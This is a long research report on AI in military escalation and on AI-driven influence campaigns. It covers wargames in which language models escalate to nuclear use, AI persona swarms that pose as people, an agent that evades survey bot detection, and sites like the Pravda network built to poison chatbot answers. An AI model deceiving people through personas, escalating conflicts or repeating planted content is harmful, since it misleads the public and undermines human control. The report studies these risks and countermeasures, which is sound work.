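The best-known test is a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in its region, and all sides had autonomous weapons.

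The players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they used these settings to show resolve, much as a government might move a warship closer to a rival's coast. But a setting chosen to look tough also determines what the weapon does when something unexpected happens. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which Wong says people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

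Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting went on until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". This result fits the American response to losing a drone in 2019, and suggests that fights between unmanned weapons are safer only as long as no people are involved. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

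Scharre's reason is that a commander can tell a soldier to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the soldier to work out what that means on the spot. Older software needs exact conditions for firing. Modern language models can follow vague instructions, but they may still misjudge an enemy's intentions.

RAND's result comes from one game about weapons that mostly did not exist. The designers had to decide how those weapons would behave, so the outcome partly reflects the designers' existing beliefs. The game is good evidence that experienced people can overlook a route to escalation, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that route is in a real crisis.

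Later experiments have mostly studied other parts of the problem. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games held in early 2023 with players who all had at least ten years of national security experience. The games randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so they tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's machines rather than how two sets of machines respond to each other.

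Other researchers have let language models make the strategic decisions. In *AI as Strategist*, models that were aware of the risks still entered escalating cycles of move and countermove, though the study describes its evidence as anecdotal. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also used AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, and say the cause of such escalation is still unknown. These models acted as leaders, a very different job from steering a drone or classifying a radar signal.

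None of these experiments connected the real control software of two rival armies. Allies could come closest by flying their swarms against each other in an exercise without revealing how they had programmed them. They could then measure whether the swarms' reactions grew or died out, and how long people took to notice. Horowitz concluded in 2026 that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers.

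### The most exposed settings

The risk of escalation is highest when rival weapons can strike each other within seconds, both sides have set them to hit back, and people can't quickly tell a mistake from an attack. It is lower when only one side has autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer say the escalation mechanism they describe would not work in that case, although the weapons could still kill the wrong people.

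Computer networks come closest to meeting all these conditions, although most automatic defences there only block or disconnect.

Disputed seas and airspace are the most worrying physical setting, because an accident there could start a war rather than enlarge one. In the Taiwan Strait, China and the United States could send unmanned boats and aircraft closer to each other than they would send crewed ones. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional scenarios in which a minor clash between AI-enabled weapons there leads to a nuclear exchange. Such scenarios can help planners find assumptions they have missed, but not estimate how likely these events are.

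Distances on the Korean Peninsula are so short that much of Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a missile warning there would probably pass from sensors on the ground and in space through automatic processing, data links and command networks before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere with it. The person who receives the warning may have a minute or two to judge a picture that software has put together.

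The front in Ukraine has more drones operating close together than anywhere else, but pilots still choose most targets, and both armies are already fighting at full intensity. More automation there would probably destroy more drones without widening the war. Escalation is a greater danger at the borders of other countries. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Nobody struck their launch sites, and Poland asked its allies for talks.

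## Does AI advice make leaders more likely to escalate?

AI advice might make leaders more likely to escalate, but nobody has shown that it does. In most experiments, language models act as the leader instead of the adviser, and how often they escalate depends heavily on the rules of the game. In a real nuclear crisis, a person would still decide, perhaps within ten minutes of a warning. But that person might rely on a summary, a forecast and a list of options that software had helped to write.

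### The first simulations

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. On each turn, the model chose up to three of 27 actions for each country, ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

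All five models escalated at some point over 14 simulated days, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes were rare. The basic version of GPT-4 escalated most severely. It was also the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like those they scored highly. This hinted that training could reduce escalation.

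### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game with later models. In his *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

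On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its intended action. Both then secretly chose their actual actions at the same time. They had 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

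| Model | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Games in which it reached a threat to destroy cities | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level of nuclear use. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond the first nuclear step. The 95 per cent figure, which made headlines, needs careful reading because Payne counts every option from a tactical nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. Three times, a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

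Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed down a quarter of the time after a nuclear step of any kind. No model chose any of the eight concessions during the tournament, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while the scenarios in the other 12 set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training had given it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne acknowledges that the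 design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### How the rules shape the result

On each turn, the player who chose the more severe action gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more they gained. A player with a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded even more, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of what a model would advise a government to do. Some of the prompts also encouraged war. According to one, whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

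Payne also included accidents, which replaced a player's nuclear step with one up to three steps more severe. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 of them, and they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning before one of those two wars and several tactical strikes before the other. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

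League and Dawson, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got a very different result. Their AI players could write any move they liked and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis in the first version, and again in a second where one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where that side had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms.

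League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They suspect the explicit goal caused the escalation, but can't rule out that Payne's fixed menu mattered too. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goal and the menu separately.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This could explain why models make threats, but not why League and Dawson's players, which presumably learned from much the same writing, avoided war until they had a goal that required winning.

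### Later tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, outside any contest, what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 kinds of crisis. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model. It is hard to say whether those rates are high without human experts' answers to the same questions.

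The advice also varied with the country being advised. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' strategies.

The models also often contradicted themselves, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use their advice. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the leader only that answer.

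*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) took the opposite approach by making a nuclear launch the winning move. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, in the last round of what the prompt called an academic game. When the country was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. When the prompt stayed in English but the model was told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

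These studies don't show whether newer models are safer, because each used different rules. GPT-5.2, for example, behaved very differently across three of them. It reached the level Payne counted as nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It launched in all 90 of Touchent's English runs, yet almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The situation and the wording made more difference than any general tendency of the model. To find out whether models have improved, researchers would have to run an old game on new models without changing it.

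### Models compared with people

In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave the same decisions in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The game offered no nuclear options. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. According to Payne's summary of the study, the models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

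Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, had earlier run crisis games with 580 human players and no language models. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively, which made them a greater danger than teams that feared being vulnerable. Fear did not make the vulnerable teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to automate a launch or let lower-ranking commanders order one.

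If that result carries over to AI advice, a model that makes leaders feel certain could be more dangerous than one that frightens them. But the result concerns cyber weapons, which don't give advice, and the CSIS games with human players focused on what the players knew about a rival's AI. A better test would give many experienced teams the same crisis, with and without a language model, and randomly vary the model's advice to see how closely the teams followed it.

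### What Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that were not on the screen. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had still thought the odds of a real attack were about even. A different officer might have reported an attack, though several more people would then have had to believe the report before anyone fired.

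A calculation with invented numbers shows why such doubts matter. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks but also raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. Over 100 million nights, they would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore signal a real attack, and an officer who considered only the 99 per cent detection rate would greatly overestimate that chance.

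The same calculation supports a different lesson from 1983, that the Soviet Union needed better sensors more than it needed a sceptical officer. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also reported missiles, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 91 per cent. If it reported none, the chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Better satellites might have distinguished the reflections from missiles and never raised the alarm.

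In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) writes that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided that people understand its risks better. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

The second opinion might not be independent. If one model combines the satellite and radar data, a single mistake can make both appear to show an attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a model on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. An enemy might also hack or deceive it. A government that trusted the model might employ fewer officers to check it, and automation bias could discourage those who remained from doing what Petrov did.

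Adding more sensors is compatible with having a sceptical officer. An officer can do little in ten minutes without good data, but needs to see each sensor's data separately, as well as the model's conclusion.

### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that psychology and the way organisations behave will affect nuclear risk more than the technology will. People tend to trust a new system too much at first and may later trust it too little, even after it has improved. The same warning software could therefore go from dangerous to helpful over a decade.

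Horowitz thinks governments will take more risks with AI if they are less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that fears losing all its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate than one with submarines that an enemy can't find, which has time to wait and check a warning.

That fear can lead to systems like the Soviet Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leadership was dead. Accounts differ, and it is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and then fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States.

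Horowitz's argument is plausible, but a country's confidence can change, for example if AI helps its rivals track its submarines.

Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne cites their earlier experiments, which suggest that people may find an automated threat more credible because nobody can easily call it off. Kahn's driver makes his threat credible in the same way, by throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Like the driver, a government then can't easily change course, even if the warning of an attack is false.

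Paul Scharre and Michael Depp were more hopeful in 2024. They argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping forces survive a first strike, as long as people did not hand their judgement to machines. Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, after AI had become much more common in military work. Their argument is consistent with Horowitz's theory, since a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to hurry.

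### What governments have promised

The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover an AI model that assesses a warning or drafts the options.

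When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. They also called for care with military AI in general. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or create any way to check compliance. It also does not ban AI from early warning or intelligence analysis, so a president could approve a launch after reading a mistaken AI summary without violating it.

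Such indirect influence is hard to exclude. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even a language model that helps staff define a problem or analyse a mission can amplify other influences on a nuclear decision. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends agreements that turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how AI could cause its systems to fail. A review could test whether the officers on duty would question a false alarm like the one in 1983 if software labelled it an attack with high confidence.

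## How do automated influence campaigns work, and what has been found?

Influence campaigns try to mislead the public. AI now writes much of their text and sometimes decides which fake account should post it, but nobody has publicly documented a campaign that ran from start to finish without people. In the best-documented cases, people chose the aims, and most of the material reached few readers, as far as anyone could measure.

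### From copied posts to AI personas

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid hundreds of people to pose as Americans online. If one person can write 100 believable comments in a shift, 10,000 comments a day take 100 people, all of whom need good English. The agency's audience was also narrow. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content on the platform. Operators who wanted more comments for less money had many accounts post the same text, which platforms could find by searching for duplicates.

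Chinese companies sell software that automates part of this work. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a system called Army Dog, which lets an administrator assign tasks to human commentators, hand out talking points and track what they post. Such a system suits campaigns in Chinese, for which the Communist Youth League has 20 million part-time volunteers. Staff who can pass as Americans or Germans are much scarcer, so language models help most with campaigns abroad.

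Language models also help campaigns publish more. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site that started using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more than twice as many articles a day, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

An AI persona swarm would automate more of an influence campaign than the writing. Schroeder and colleagues define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Accounts that copy posts also share a goal, but they can't hold or remember a conversation.

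### How a campaign runs

A campaign starts with an aim, such as weakening support for arms deliveries, and an audience. Software can collect public posts, map who replies to whom, and sort people by their interests and opinions. It might find that 300 accounts write most of the posts in a regional farming group, and that their owners are angry about fuel prices. People still set the aim, and usually approve the audience, because someone is paying for a particular result.

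The software keeps a file for each fake persona with a name, age, town, job, opinions, writing style and earlier posts. The model reads this file before it writes, so that new posts are consistent with old ones. Opening the accounts is harder, because platforms ask for working phone numbers and block suspicious registrations. Operators get round this by buying phone verification from specialised sellers. Researchers at Cambridge found in 2025 that verifying one fake account with an American number cost about 26 cents on average, or about $260 for 1,000 accounts.

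To produce a message, the software gives the model the persona's file, the post to answer and the point to make. The model can turn one claim into a nurse's complaint, a joke or a sceptical question. It can get local details wrong, so a careful operator reads a sample of the messages before they are posted.

The software then counts views, replies and shares, and produces more of what worked. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could run millions of small tests of competing messages. The size of the audience limits this more than computing power does. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two versions of a message takes 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² views per version, where p is the average reply rate and d is the difference between the two rates. If 2 per cent of viewers reply to one version and 2.5 per cent to the other, each version needs about 14,000 views, so a million such tests would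 take 28 billion views. If the better version got replies from 4 per cent of viewers, about 1,200 views each would be enough. A campaign with a small audience can therefore detect only large differences between messages.

A swarm is a group of personas that act in coordination. A planning agent can have one persona raise a claim, two others agree for different reasons, and a fourth ask a seemingly innocent question. The 2025 preprint *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* predicted that, in the near term, people would keep directing swarms while agents made limited adjustments. People also tend to manage payments, servers and employees, and to decide what to do when a platform bans half the accounts.

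### False consensus and harassment

The *Science* article has 22 authors, including Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. Their main worry is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can make one operator's view look like the view of hundreds of unconnected people.

False consensus also damages a group's ability to work out what is true. When 100 people estimate something independently, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is often more accurate than most individual guesses. If 50 of the 100 are personas that all give twice the true figure, the average will be 50 per cent too high even when the real people are right. Adding more personas increases the error, although to a reader it looks like stronger agreement.

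Harassment can work even if nobody believes the messages, so evidence that propaganda rarely changes opinions offers little reassurance about it. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or a local official and adapt to the target's responses. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the target may have left public life before a monitoring team can tell the campaign from real criticism.

The article says these harms depend on how platforms rank posts, whether platforms profit from fake engagement, and how people respond. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on professional news. The article draws on earlier research and does not measure a real swarm.

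### Experiments with coordinating agents

Gian Marco Orlando, Luca Luceri and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a script. They built a simulated social network in which ten agents promoted a political candidate and 40 others behaved like ordinary users. In one version, the ten agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they discussed strategy and voted on it. Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as those that discussed and voted, amplifying each other's posts and converging on the same messages.

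All the ordinary users were AI models too, so the experiment shows that agents can organise a campaign, but not that people would believe it. The closer coordination also left clearer traces of the kind investigators look for, as the agents' connections became denser, their wording more alike and their sharing more synchronised.

Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2024) simulated how posts spread through a network copied from real Twitter accounts. Their fake accounts followed simple rules and did not use language models. Getting real users to follow the fake accounts did the most damage, cutting the average quality of posts by more than half. When the fake accounts also flooded the network with appealing but poor content, the loss rose to about 70 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about what people share, but they suggest that gaining followers does more damage than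 posting a lot.

The closest thing to a field test was a University of Zurich experiment that caused a scandal. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The researchers said no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The test showed that AI personas can pass as people in a real forum, but not that a swarm can, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting and the accounts did not work as a team.

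### The documented campaigns

The evidence about real campaigns comes from AI companies' records, public websites and leaked documents. The AI companies' records are the most direct evidence of what AI did. The leaked documents mainly show what a company hoped to sell.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What AI did | Size and measured audience | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona network for hire, disclosed in 2025 | A commercial operator with several clients | Wrote comments and decided when accounts should comment, like or share | Over 100 personas; contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral | Anthropic's records |
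| Articles on the Iran war, disclosed in October 2026 | Iranian actors | Refined articles and pitches, wrote comments | A dozen online outlets published the material; readership not established | OpenAI's records |
| Posts on tariffs and data centres, disclosed in June 2026 | Chinese-linked groups | Wrote slogans and made cartoons | Apparently little impact | OpenAI's records |
| Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin operators | Little clear use of AI agents; mostly automated copying and translation | Hundreds of domains with few human visitors | Public websites |
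| Fake local news in 14 US states, reported in October 2026 | Unknown | Unclear; the text was aimed at AI crawlers | 460 pages; chatbots cited some, but human readership is unknown | Public websites and tests of chatbots |
| GoLaxy's Smart Propaganda System | A Beijing company | By its own account, profiled people and ran personas | No measured audience | Leaked documents |

The persona network that Anthropic reported comes closest to the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Claude chose which personas reacted to which posts, based on each persona's political outlook, and the network operated on both X and Facebook. Its operators aimed for lasting relationships with real users instead of viral posts. People still ran the business and took clients' orders, so the service was only partly automated.

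Other disclosures show AI in a narrower role. Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons criticising American policy. The effort had little apparent effect, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) reports that a Russian operation used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire employees who did not know whom they worked for. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

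Large campaigns that use AI can still need many staff. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation with hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. A status report in that operation mentioned 300 operators in one province.

### GoLaxy

In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They have since published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, according to Lawfare, an American legal website. The documents link the system to campaigns around Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy also held profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other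 Americans, according to Defense One (2025).

Accounts differ on how advanced the system was. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the two researchers wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations", and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also described its AI personas as "already operational". But Ohlberg reports that researchers who examined the accounts named in the files found them at an early stage of development and not yet engaged in sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and most systems in the Chinese industry still depended on human operators.

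Ohlberg's reading deserves more weight on the degree of automation because it relies partly on the accounts themselves. A company's internal papers may exaggerate what its product can do. The profiles show an interest in American politicians, but Firstpost reports that no direct campaign against Americans had been seen. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or worked on elections.

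### Writing for chatbots

Some campaigns now write for chatbots as well as people. A developer may collect the text as training data, in which case it can affect a chatbot's answers only after the next round of training, possibly months later. A chatbot may also search the web while answering a question and summarise what it finds. A new page can then influence answers as soon as a search engine lists it, but loses that influence if the search engine drops it.

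The Pravda network seems to aim at both. It republishes Russian state media and Telegram posts in dozens of languages, and in 2024 French investigators linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites duplicate articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and attract few people, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is aimed mainly at the crawlers that collect text for AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that the network's main English site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

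Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda vary widely. Lawfare reports that in NewsGuard's July 2024 audit, ten leading models repeated stories linked to Storm-1516, another Russian operation, 31.75 per cent of the time. Drozdiak reports that in July 2026 CASM Technology, a research laboratory, found that chatbots cited a Russian propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. But when Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned four chatbots, only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda network.

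Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited Pravda on subjects where few better sources existed, and saw little evidence that the network had altered the models' training. This would help explain why the rates differ so much, since a test about obscure false stories will produce more failures than one about widely reported events. Many news organisations block AI crawlers for copyright reasons, which may leave chatbots with few good sources on more subjects.

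Local elections are full of such gaps, and someone exploited them before the November 2026 American midterms. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports that VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, first found 37 websites in six states and later 460 pages covering 14 states. The sites had names such as "Peach State Bulletin" and cited one another. They repeated hundreds of times, with small changes in wording, that a candidate was "the stronger choice" on housing, taxes or another issue. Their settings explicitly allowed the main American AI companies to collect the text.

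Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, examined ten of these sites for the American broadcaster NPR. Each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon's 16 stories were all about the same candidate. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test answers, about half the total. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

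Anyone could repeat the tests, so the evidence that these sites existed and that chatbots used them is strong. The evidence for automation is weak because either an AI model or a simple template that swaps "housing" for "taxes" could have produced the pages.

Campaigns can also use this method openly. In tests, The Washington Post found The Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man, in 22 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 75 per cent of Copilot's, according to *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). All these percentages are based on questions that journalists or researchers chose, so they don't measure how many voters asked something similar, read the answer or followed the link.

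### Has any campaign run by itself?

A fully autonomous campaign would work like the cyberattack that Google reported in November 2026. People could build the system and set its aim, but software would then choose audiences, run accounts, write messages and adapt without anyone approving its decisions. Public evidence does not show that any of the campaigns above worked this way. The Pravda network publishes automatically, but it copies articles on a schedule and adapts little. GoLaxy described a system much closer to full autonomy, but there is no evidence that it ran such a system outside tests.

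AI agents may already be good enough to run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak that they make this easy. An operator may still want to check the output, because one persona that contradicts itself or reveals its instructions can expose the others.

### How investigators find coordination

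Checking accounts one at a time is becoming an unreliable way to detect automation. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that evaded 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attempts to detect automated survey answers. A model that can keep up a consistent identity through a questionnaire can probably do so in a comment thread, although surveys differ from social media.

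Investigators therefore look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. In an invented example, 1,000 links about an election circulate in a week, and each account shares ten of them at random. The chance that two unconnected accounts have at least five links in common is about one in 130 million. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, so investigators would expect to find no such pair, or perhaps one. If they found 200, they would have good reason to look closer.

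Real people may share the same links because they follow the same news, and a trade union may ask its members to post on the same afternoon. Investigators can allow for this by giving more weight to rare links than to popular ones, and by comparing timing, wording and who amplifies whom. They also look for technical traces such as shared servers, payment details or website templates. Platforms hold much of this information, so outside researchers often have only public posts to work from.

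A swarm can make detection harder by having each persona post different links at different times and in different words. But the personas must appear in the same discussions and support the same claim, or readers won't see a consensus. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. If they do, this pattern alone would not prove who was behind the posts.

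AI companies can also find campaigns in their own records, as they do with cyberattacks, unless the operators run open models on their own computers. The Chinese operation with 300 staff in one province used locally installed models for some of its work. OpenAI learned about it largely because someone asked ChatGPT to help draft a status report.

Public disclosure can also come late. Anthropic published its account of Russian propaganda against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, in September 2026, about a year after the election it concerned. Fewer US officials are now looking for foreign influence campaigns, because the Trump administration has closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and dismantled the intelligence agencies' centre for countering them.

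The public record therefore overrepresents careless campaigns. Investigators could estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing lists, as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If a platform had found 20 campaigns and an AI company 15, with three on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 3, or 100. This estimate would probably be too low, because both lists would mostly contain the campaigns that were easiest to find.

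## Do these campaigns change opinions, and can institutions respond in time?

Language models can change people's political opinions in experiments where participants agree to a long conversation. Nobody has shown that a covert campaign has swung an election, though a small effect would be hard to detect. Institutions can expose a fake quickly, but often not before many people have seen it. In October 2026, fact-checkers took a little over a day to debunk an apparently AI-generated video about a Senate candidate in Texas, which by then had more than 850,000 views.

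The number of people who see a message (its reach) doesn't show how far it changes their views (its persuasion), though reports on influence campaigns often treat a large audience as proof of a large effect. A video with a million views may persuade nobody. A campaign affects an election only if it changes the behaviour of enough people who can vote in it, so even a persuasive video may have little effect if its viewers are mostly foreigners.

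### Experiments with chatbots

In December 2025 *Science* published the largest persuasion study so far, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group. The average conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The most persuasive version moved them 15.9 points. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

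Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it to use as many facts as possible made it 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The small effect of tailoring casts doubt on the theory that psychological profiles, like those GoLaxy advertised, are what make AI propaganda dangerous.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in the most persuasive version were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average one. A model required to make more factual claims probably runs out of ones it can state accurately.

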